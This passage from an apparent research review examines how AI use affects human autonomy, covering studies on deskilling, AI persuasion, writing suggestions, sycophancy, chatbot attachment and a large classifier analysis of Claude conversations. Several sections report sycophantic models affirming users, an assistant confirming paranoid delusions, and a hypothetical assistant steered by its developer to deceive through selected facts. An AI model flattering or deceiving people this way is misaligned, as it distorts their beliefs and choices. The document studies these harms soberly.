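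These figures do not show that asking for answers caused the decline, because participants chose how to use the AI. Someone who wants to finish quickly may ask for answers and later skip hard problems without one causing the other. The groups had done about equally well on the opening problems, but those were too easy to reveal who gives up when the work gets hard. People who ignored the AI solved 89% of the final fraction problems, against 77% in the control group, although neither group had used any AI. This is probably because the people who ignored it were already more able or determined, and similar differences may also explain the decline among those who asked for answers.

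The third experiment used reading passages from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admissions test. The AI group again solved fewer of the final problems and skipped more, and both differences were significant. Liu and colleagues also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, since nobody could have read the passage in that time. This is better evidence of reduced persistence than the first experiment, but the sample was small, and the researchers had only one opening question to check people's ability.

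Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why persistence might fall. People who see AI finish tasks in seconds may come to expect that speed, so working alone feels harder. People who never struggle with a problem may also never find out what they can manage. The experiments did not test either explanation. A simpler explanation for the difference in solve rates is that the control group may have been better practised, since it had done more fractions itself and had seen the correct solution after each mistake. Each session lasted about a quarter of an hour, with the test at the end, so the experiments cannot show whether the effects would have lasted until the next day.

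### Programmers, pupils and puzzle-solvers

Research on people learning skills they might use at work has found similar results. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, and gave some of them, chosen at random, access to AI. Contractor and Reyes report that the developers with AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) write in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* that the affected skills included reading code and finding faults in it, which programmers need to catch an AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin also saw some developers use the AI in ways that kept them thinking and preserved their learning.

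Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics practice among about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who used an AI tool that would give direct answers did better on the practice problems. But in a closed-book test during the same 90-minute session, they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI, according to *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026). Another version of the tool, which gave hints written by teachers and withheld the solutions, largely removed the harm, Trattner reports.

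Wu and colleagues ran their own logic-puzzle experiment and analysed results from 124 people. Participants had to put six objects in order from five clues. They first worked without help. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could trade points for hints from a simulated AI, each giving the correct position of one object. All three groups then worked without help again. Each hint used up a fraction of a point, nearly twice as much in one group as in the other.

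All three groups improved. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without hints, 1.66 in the group with expensive hints and 1.32 in the group with cheap hints. So if cheap hints did any harm, they slowed learning rather than destroying an existing skill. Even the slowing is uncertain, because the difference between the no-hint and cheap-hint groups passes only a lenient statistical test. All three groups were also about equally accurate at the end, though the cheap-hint group took longer. Participants who spent more of the middle period working alone tended to improve more, whereas the number of hints they bought was unrelated to improvement. But participants chose how long to try, so this is only an association, as with the answer-seekers in Liu and colleagues' study.

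AI help can also leave later performance largely unchanged. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), half of the 153 students in a mathematical proof course, chosen at random, got access to AI earlier than the rest. Their homework scores were 2.56 points higher after adjustment for earlier homework. On an exam without AI, they averaged 70 and the others averaged 72, a difference that could be due to chance. Trattner describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI help improved performance on a decision-making task while it was available, with no detectable gain or loss of skill afterwards.

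### Studies lasting months

Experiments that last minutes cannot show the effects of years of AI use. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 secondary-school pupils in one Chinese county over 30 months and compared those who had started using AI with those who never did. Six months after pupils started, their homework scores were 18% higher and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Losses on the high-school and college entrance exams built up more slowly, reaching 24% and 18% respectively after about two years.

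About four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that the AI was doing it for them. The losses were concentrated among these pupils. AI users did almost as well in exams as non-users if they spent as long on their homework.

Strömberg and colleagues did not assign AI to anyone, and they relied on pupils to report when they had started using it. A pupil might have turned to AI because she had lost interest in school, in which case her scores would have fallen anyway. But users and non-users had almost identical scores before the users started. Falls of more than 20% over six months were also extremely rare among pupils who were not using AI, and the researchers found only five.

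The effect is still surprisingly large. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), or about half that if the spread is measured within each subject. For comparison, a review of randomised trials in schools found a median improvement of 0.10 standard deviations. The two-year figures also describe pupils who had started using AI by the middle of 2023, when few of their classmates used it. Across all AI users, entrance-exam scores were about 7% lower.

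Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. In a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays than the others when working without AI. They reported enjoying the work more. The few who mostly had the AI write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but not a week later.

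Time may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Both groups of undergraduates had the same limited time, and those with AI spent slightly less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. The Chinese pupils could finish early, and most of those who used AI did. AI may help people learn more from each hour of study while also leading them to study for fewer hours. The undergraduates also knew that they would be tested without AI and that their payment depended on how well they did.

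The largest trial that found a benefit lasted three semesters. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, encouraged lecturers to build AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science and mathematics. They made practice tutors, simulated clients for students to interview, and coaches that asked questions. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. Across about 7,200 students, the tools raised scores in exams taken without AI by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared class averages, and 0.32 when they compared individual students.

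The student-level estimate is imprecise, with a range of 0.06 to 0.59, and the trial was too small to show which of the tools worked. Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use chatbots on their own, so the gain may be relative to ordinary AI use as much as to no AI. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that regular AI use necessarily leaves people less able to work without it.

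### Doctors who already had the skill

Students mostly risk failing to acquire a skill. The best-known evidence that AI makes experienced people lose one comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to help find adenomas. They compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

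The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth.

A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the AI caused the fall, because it does not show what would have happened without the AI. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the rate may have varied with the season or already been falling. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have been looking less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing them out. Inattention might be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

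In a press release on the science news site Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, calls it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". *Augmentation or erosion?* more cautiously treats the study as an early signal. According to the press release, the results may not apply to less experienced doctors, who might be affected more.

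### Which skills autonomy needs

Some losses of skill would barely affect people's autonomy. Sailors used to work out their position from the height of the sun and stars above the horizon, and a satellite receiver now does this for them. A sailor who cannot navigate by the stars still decides where to go and why. Losing this backup could be fatal if her receiver fails in mid-ocean, so a navy may have good reason to keep teaching celestial navigation, but for the sake of safety rather than autonomy.

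Losing the ability to weigh evidence is more serious, because people use it to choose their goals and to decide whom to trust. The accountant can let the assistant read contracts for her, but she has to weigh evidence about the assistant to decide whether to trust it. Weighing evidence is part of competence because without that ability she cannot tell when delegating has become a mistake.

Persistence matters in a similar way, since competence includes self-regulation. To remain autonomous while relying on her assistant, the accountant must still be able to do without it. She must be able to relearn how to read contracts well, even if she cannot do it today, and that would take weeks of slow and sometimes frustrating work. If she now gives up on anything that takes more than a minute, she may be stuck relying on the assistant even after she regrets it.

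Many skills fall somewhere between these cases. A calculator can handle fractions, but Liu and colleagues argue that people who have not mastered them cannot go on to algebra, just as people who cannot understand a passage cannot read critically. An adult who learned fractions at school and has since forgotten them has already had most of the benefit, while a child who never learns them may be unable to acquire the skills that build on them. Never acquiring basic skills is therefore probably a greater threat to autonomy than losing them later.

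By this standard, the colonoscopy study has little bearing on autonomy. A doctor who misses adenomas endangers her patients, but she can still set her own goals and act on them. The results on reading are more relevant, because someone who cannot follow a text has to trust another person's summary of it. The losses among Chinese pupils, which were largest in social subjects such as politics and geography, are also more relevant, though exams in these subjects may reward memory more than judgement.

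Research that directly measures people's ability to weigh evidence is scarce. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading technical AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling, though this search would miss work by researchers in education and medicine, who publish elsewhere. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people checked claims in conversation with an AI. Participants judged claims more accurately with its help, but their accuracy before receiving help in each session did not detectably improve over the four weeks. Their accuracy on new claims straight after using the AI declined from week to week. The study had no comparison group that went without AI throughout, so the decline could be due to boredom or harder claims.

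## Influence on beliefs, values and attachments

A person can keep all her skills and still lose autonomy if the beliefs and values she reasons from stop being her own, which is a loss of authenticity. Whether influence causes this loss depends on how the influence works.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Rational persuasion means offering someone reasons and leaving her to weigh them. Deception means deliberately giving her a false belief. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but roughly it means influencing someone in a way that bypasses her judgement. A friend who shows the accountant the smaller company's accounts is persuading her. A recruiter who invents a rival candidate is deceiving her. A recruiter who phones only on Sunday evenings, because he has learned that she dreads Mondays, is manipulating her even if everything he tells her is true.

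Now suppose her AI assistant says only true things, but its developer earns a fee when users join the smaller company and has set the assistant up to choose facts that favour the move. It tells her that the work is varied, that people stay for years and that her parents would be twenty minutes away. It leaves out that the company lost its largest client in the spring. If she concludes that the company is secure, the developer has deceived her even though every statement was true. Even if she draws no conclusion about the company's finances, she wrongly believes that the assistant picked these facts for their importance to her.

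Selecting facts can be acceptable. A barrister leaves out facts that would hurt her client, but jurors know this is her job and will also hear from the other side. The accountant doesn't know the assistant's purpose, so she cannot allow for it. A reasonable test is therefore whether the facts would still persuade her if she knew how the assistant had chosen them. The test is imperfect because people can still be swayed by something they know they should discount.

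The test applies even if nobody meant to steer the accountant. Training can produce answers that bypass people's judgement without anybody planning it. Intent matters when deciding whom to blame, but her loss is the same either way.

### Contests with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the proposals and could win up to £1,000.

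| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points, against control) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters lost to the AI even though they had practised against it and seen what it would have written in their place. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over them disappeared. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

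The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Among both human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims were more persuasive. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

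Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why more claims persuade more, so it is unclear whether this is rational persuasion, even though the AI gave people reasons. A longer list may be more likely to contain an argument that matters to a particular person, in which case she is weighing reasons. But people may instead be treating the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. Even a person who weighs the reasons carefully can be misled if they are false.

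In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore seems to do little lasting harm to authenticity. Daily conversations might do more, but the experiments did not test them.

In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI instructed to raise donations increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a professional fundraising firm increased it by 7 pence. The AI in the lottery experiment, which left donations unchanged, had not been instructed to raise them.

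An assistant with years of information about its user might persuade her more effectively by choosing facts to suit her. The evidence on whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. It also describes an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which personalisation had only small effects.

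### Writing with suggestions

A writing assistant can influence its user without arguing with her. In the social media experiment mentioned earlier, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues surveyed the 1,506 participants after they finished writing (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). The biased assistant affected its users' survey answers as well as their posts, which is evidence that it changed what they thought, at least briefly. But people who have just written an argument may report opinions that match it, wherever the argument came from, so the survey cannot show that the change would last.

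*Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain how this happens. It combines interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 sessions of writing with AI. Writers often read the AI's suggestions before working out their own ideas and then developed those suggestions. They didn't notice the AI's influence and felt in full control, because they could always edit the text.

People seldom use that freedom. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults received AI-written paragraphs meant to express their views on political questions, based on what they had already written or on their ratings. The researchers asked them to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and mostly in minor ways. Some paragraphs may have needed no changes, and participants may not have believed every sentence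 they left in place. Still, if writers rarely change the AI's text, their freedom to do so does little to protect them from its influence.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Ordinary training can make an assistant take its user's side even if no one tells it to. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers refine it partly on people's judgements of its answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit scores to their choices. They model the probability that people prefer an answer with score *a* to one with score *b* as 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). They then train the model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much from the version they started with.

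Suppose the assistant is equally likely to agree that the accountant's manager is unreasonable or to ask whether a bad week has affected her view. If people prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time, that answer scores about 0.2 higher. With a fairly weak penalty, such as 0.1, idealised training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the assistant ends up giving it 88% of the time, up from 50%. The calculation does not depend on whether her manager is unreasonable.

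Real training is messier than this, but existing models are often sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models were also given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average they sided with the writer in 51% of cases. These tests took place in 2025, and newer models may behave differently. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI responded by pointing to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

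### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI-written reply. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI that endorsed their actions or one that did not.

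After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, participants trusted a reply less if the researchers said it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. Knowing that advice comes from an AI may therefore not protect people enough, although these participants did not know that the researchers had chosen the reply for its sycophancy.

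The comparison makes the effect hard to interpret. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the other AI in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Part of the gap may therefore come from people feeling guiltier after that AI criticised them. The researchers had no neutral AI for comparison, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. They also could not know who had been at fault in the real conflicts, and a participant who had done nothing wrong was reasonably reluctant to apologise.

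Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral AI, made by removing validating language from its answers. In an experiment with 1,099 people discussing conflicts, the sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more than the neutral AI did, or make them worse at seeing that person's side. Blaming someone and seeing their side are different from being willing to apologise, so both sets of results could be right. But this experiment suggests that sycophancy distorts people's judgement less than the comparison with a disapproving AI implies.

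The evidence that people like sycophancy is firmer. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that trains on its users' approval, or wants them to come back, therefore has a reason to keep some of the flattery.

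### Attachment to chatbots

Feeling understood can also lead to emotional dependence, in which a person relies on a chatbot for comfort or company and finds it hard to do without. Some products, such as Replika, are made mainly for companionship, but people can also become attached to general assistants. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace this attachment partly to language. People normally encounter fluent, responsive language only from other people, so they tend to sense a mind behind it, and may do so even when they know they are talking to a computer.

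Much of the evidence on emotional use of AI cannot show cause and effect. Surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but anxious and depressed people may seek out chatbots more. More positive findings have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) draws on a sample of about 4.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant. In conversations involving coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice, users' last three messages were typically slightly more positive than their first three. But these users' moods might have improved anyway, and the tone of a message is a poor measure of well-being.

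Random assignment deals with this problem, because people given the chatbot do not differ systematically from those who aren't. In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Over three weeks, those with an AI each had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic AI felt better after their conversations than people who used the other versions. By the end they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. But they were less satisfied than the neutral group with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend detectably less time with others, and their overall emotional well-being was not detectably different, in line with the trial by Luettgau and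 colleagues.

A gap of 0.19 points is small, and the trial is weak evidence about the effects of heavy use. Participants talked to the AI on a schedule, and it kept no memory of them between conversations, whereas a companion product may store information about its user for years. An average over ordinary volunteers is also little help in understanding the few people who become severely dependent. Reports of individual cases, some involving delusions or suicide, show that terrible outcomes occur among chatbot users, but not how often the chatbot caused them.

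Dependence on a chatbot, like dependence on a friend, does not always reduce autonomy. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may be living as he wants to. He has lost autonomy if he would rather see his old friends but can't break the habit. He is also vulnerable in a way he may not realise, because the company can change the chatbot's personality or raise its price once he cares about it.

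### Whose values decide whether a change is a loss?

The widower who wants to stop has a complaint by his own standards, but it is harder to say what has gone wrong when a person's standards have changed. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have adjusted them to fit the available options, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. An AI system could change people's preferences in a similar way by making one option very easy. Suppose that the accountant used to value her friends' bluntness. After two years with an agreeable assistant, she finds them tiring, sees them less and says she has outgrown them. She now considers this an improvement, though by her old values it is a loss.

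A person's old values can't be the only standard for judging whether a change in their values is a loss, because every religious conversion and change of heart would then count as one. Their new values can't be the only standard either, because manipulation would then never count as a loss if it was thorough enough to make the victim approve of the result.

One answer depends on the history of the change. The accountant's new preference is her own if she came to it by experience and argument, and suspect if it came from flattery she did not recognise. This explains how two people can hold the same value but only one of them authentically. But a theory of this kind needs a way to identify bad histories that does not count an ordinary upbringing as one. A bad history can also have a good result. Someone tricked into volunteering by a friend may learn about the trick, laugh, and carry on because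 she has come to care about the work.

Her case is a reason to ask instead what a person would endorse if she knew all the facts, including how she had changed, and had time to think. Under this test, people can adopt a value whatever its origin. But the test doesn't specify which values the person should use when reflecting. If the accountant uses her new values, she may approve of them for the same reason she holds them. If she has to set them aside, it is unclear what she would judge them by. At best she can approximate the test, perhaps by spending a month without the assistant and talking to a friend who remembers what she used to care about.

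Later regret has the advantage of being observable. If the accountant wishes at 50 that she had kept her friends, outsiders can call the change a loss without imposing their own values. But people also regret sound decisions that turned out badly, and someone whose values have changed completely may never regret anything. Regret is therefore some evidence of a loss, but its absence proves very little, especially in studies that follow people for only a few weeks.

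Of the three tests, history best explains why the change is a loss, because thorough manipulation could pass the other two. The volunteer kept her value after learning the truth, which shows that a bad history need not count against a value for ever. The accountant's case depends on whether she could have seen what the assistant's constant agreement was doing to her and resisted it. If she could, her new preference may be her own, even if her old friends think it a poor one. In practice, nobody may be able to tell whether she could.

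### When influence helps

AI can also undo earlier manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI led people to give up conspiracy theories, and other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt them. Suppose a father refuses to vaccinate his children because misleading videos have convinced him that vaccines are dangerous. An AI gives him evidence that he can check, and he changes his mind. This influence increases his autonomy because he has always wanted his children to be healthy and is now better able to protect them.

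It does so only if the evidence is sound, since people seem to find false claims about as convincing as true ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

An assistant might also help people work out what they already value. It could ask the accountant whether she would still want to leave if her manager left first. If she realises that she would stay, she has learned that she wants a different manager more than a different job, and the assistant did not give her that wish. The challenging AI that Ibrahim and colleagues tested was closer to this, since it questioned people's views and offered counterarguments. Those who preferred it were more likely than those who preferred the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective advice. But the experiments did not test whether it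 helped anyone understand their own values, and most people chose a different AI.

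## How effects on autonomy can be measured

Researchers have to infer losses of autonomy from what people say, what they decide and how they manage without AI. They can't directly observe, for example, whether the accountant could have noticed and resisted her assistant's flattery.

A measure is valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure, which is hard to achieve for autonomy. A valid measure must detect a loss of authenticity, agency or competence even if the person hasn't noticed it, and exclude changes that are not losses, such as a change of mind after rational persuasion. As with tests of skill, researchers also need a comparison group, because people change their jobs, friends and values whether or not they use AI.

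Over-reliance rates and tests of how people perform without the AI measure parts of autonomy, but neither shows whether people's goals are their own. There is also no agreed definition of autonomy, so two studies of it can measure different things.

### Feeling autonomous

Psychologists working in Self-Determination Theory usually measure autonomy with questionnaires. People rate how far they agree that they feel free to choose what they do, or that their decisions reflect what they really want. The ratings are cheap to collect, and they are useful because people know better than anyone else whether they feel controlled, and feeling controlled is unpleasant in itself.

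But felt autonomy can rise while actual autonomy falls. Suppose the accountant agonises over decisions and rates her autonomy at 4 out of 7. After a year with an assistant that supplies reasons for whatever she is inclined to do, she rates it at 6, though she has stopped noticing errors in its summaries and now chooses only from options it suggests. Both ratings are honest. The second is higher because the assistant has relieved her of the doubt and effort that made her feel constrained. She may also have forgotten what it was like to reach a decision alone, so that a 6 no longer means what it would have meant a year ago.

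Conversely, a person can feel less free even though she understands her position better, for example after an adviser helps her see that her contract bars her from working for a competitor.

An experiment by Liao and Sundar, which Trattner describes, shows why researchers should measure feelings and behaviour separately. Participants used a misleading AI assistant, and some versions allowed or required them to check its claims. People who had these versions trusted the assistant less, as they should have, but the researchers detected no difference in how much agency they felt they had. Researchers who asked only about agency would have missed a useful change in how people dealt with a bad source.

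### Three kinds of distortion

Questionnaires and short experiments provide little evidence about ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her values, or her actions go against those values.

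Anthropic's summary of the study illustrates the definition with someone who, much like the accountant, is deciding whether to quit her job. Reality distortion would occur if Claude gave her false ideas about which other jobs would suit her. Value judgement distortion would occur if she began to put pay and job titles above the creative fulfilment she actually cares about. Action distortion would occur if Claude wrote a cover letter that stressed qualifications she wasn't sure of and didn't say why she wanted the job, and she sent it unchanged.

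This definition covers less than autonomy does. It concerns how things turn out for a person in her situation, so it leaves out how many options she has. It also leaves out lost skills unless they affect her beliefs, value judgements or actions. An accountant who can no longer read a contract is not situationally disempowered if her assistant happens to summarise every contract correctly.

A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are or what she did after the conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. In their example, a doctor could disempower a patient because the doctor controls her access to medicines and shapes how she understands her illness. Whether this happens depends on whether the doctor does what the patient would consider to be in her interests.

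They rated the potential for each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, an AI that fails to correct a mistaken statistic is rated mild, while one that confirms a delusion or makes up information is rated severe. The other two scales depend more on what the user delegates to the AI. Value judgement distortion potential is severe when she systematically leaves moral judgements to it, and action distortion potential is severe when she lets it make many decisions in different parts of her life. A user whose AI shared her values could therefore get a severe rating even though nothing was distorted.

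Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which do not count as disempowerment but might make it more likely:

- authority projection, in which the user treats the AI as a superior, in extreme cases calling it "Master";
- attachment, such as regarding it as a romantic partner;
- reliance and dependency, in which she struggles to get through the day without it;
- vulnerability, such as a bereavement or a mental health crisis.

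### From 1.5 million conversations to a rate

The analysis had four stages. First, a small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233 of the 1,499,397 conversations. Second, a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation on the three kinds of distortion and the four amplifying factors. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. Third, it wrote structured summaries of how the user and the AI had behaved. Finally, software grouped similar summaries and a model described each group, so the researchers could study common patterns without reading private conversations.

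The table gives approximate rates for the whole sample, combining figures from the paper and from Anthropic's summary.

| Distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

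Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. At that rate, Sharma and colleagues point out, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. The most common cause was flattery, while outright invention was rare. Claude endorsed what users already believed, including theories that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them, and many users responded with more elaborate versions.

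The rate varied widely by subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, though the chart in Anthropic's summary puts it nearer 9.5%. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An assistant that people use mainly for personal matters could have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it behaved identically.

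Conversations with stronger amplifying factors also tended to have more disempowerment potential. Severe vulnerability was the most common of these factors, at about one conversation in 300. The association may partly reflect the method, because the same model rated both from the same transcript. If a user wrote "you know better than me", the model could count this as evidence of both authority projection and delegated judgement.

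### Why rare events are hard to count

When something is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.076% of conversations have severe reality distortion potential, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The 90% and 0.1% rates are illustrative. In a million conversations, 760 are severe and the classifier catches 684 of them. It also flags 999 of the 999,240 that are not severe. So 684 of its 1,683 flags, or about 41%, are correct, even though it misclassifies only about one conversation in a thousand.

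The false-alarm rate in the actual study must have been lower than this. Sharma and colleagues' classifier flagged 0.076% of conversations in total, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced more flags than that even if no conversation had been severe. But smaller error rates would still matter. If 0.076% is the share flagged, and the classifier caught 90% of severe cases, the true rate would depend on false alarms as follows:

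| False-alarm rate | True rate of severe cases | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.084% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.073% | 87% |
| 0.025% | 0.057% | 67% |
| 0.05% | 0.029% | 34% |

Screening reduces the problem because the conversations it removes cannot cause false alarms later. But if the main classifier had wrongly flagged just 1% of the remaining 110,233 conversations, it would have produced about 1,100 false alarms, nearly as many as all the flags in the study.

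Sharma and colleagues tested the classifier on 50 conversations, which a person also rated on all seven scales. Its ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The second standard is lenient, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones.

The 50 conversations included extra cases that looked severe, which is a sensible way to test whether the classifier recognises severe cases. But 50 conversations are far too few to measure a very low false-alarm rate. As a rule of thumb, if a classifier makes no mistakes in *n* cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. To be confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations that people had judged not to be severe, with no false alarms. For 0.01%, they would need about 30,000.

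The method also misses some cases, which would make the true rate higher. In a separate check, the screening stage dropped about 12% of the conversations that the main classifier would have rated as having moderate or severe distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues accept that their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise count.

The comparison between subjects is more reliable. If the true rate were 8%, the hypothetical classifier with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be right about 99% of the time when it flagged a conversation. In practice it would probably confuse mild with moderate cases more often than that, but this is unlikely to explain why the rate for conversations about relationships is at least eight times the rate for those about software.

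### Potential and actual harm

The harm a conversation does may not match its potential for harm. A conversation with mild potential may end a marriage. If a chatbot agrees with a man that his neighbours are spying on him, the potential is severe, but the conversation may do no harm because he mentions it to his sister and she talks him out of the belief.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm within the conversations. Some users said they had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Others said they had sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Signs of reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of action distortion in 0.018%. Given the rates of moderate and severe potential, signs of actual distortion appeared in roughly one in ten conversations with the potential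 to distort beliefs and about one in fifty with the potential to distort actions.

Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound, because people who regret a message seldom return to tell the chatbot. That is plausible if false alarms are rare, but they checked this part of the classifier on only a handful of examples. Regret is also an imperfect sign, since people regret sound decisions too.

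The lack of evidence for actual value judgement distortion is even harder to interpret, because a user whose values had shifted without her noticing would have nothing to report. The method is therefore weakest for authenticity, where people are least likely to notice a loss.

### Approval and the rise over time

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this was true for all three kinds of distortion.

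Where users appeared to have acted on distorted beliefs, approval was still above average. It fell below average where there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. But this drop is partly a result of the method, because the classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. The figure for value judgements is especially weak evidence, because the researchers had found no real examples on which to check that classifier.

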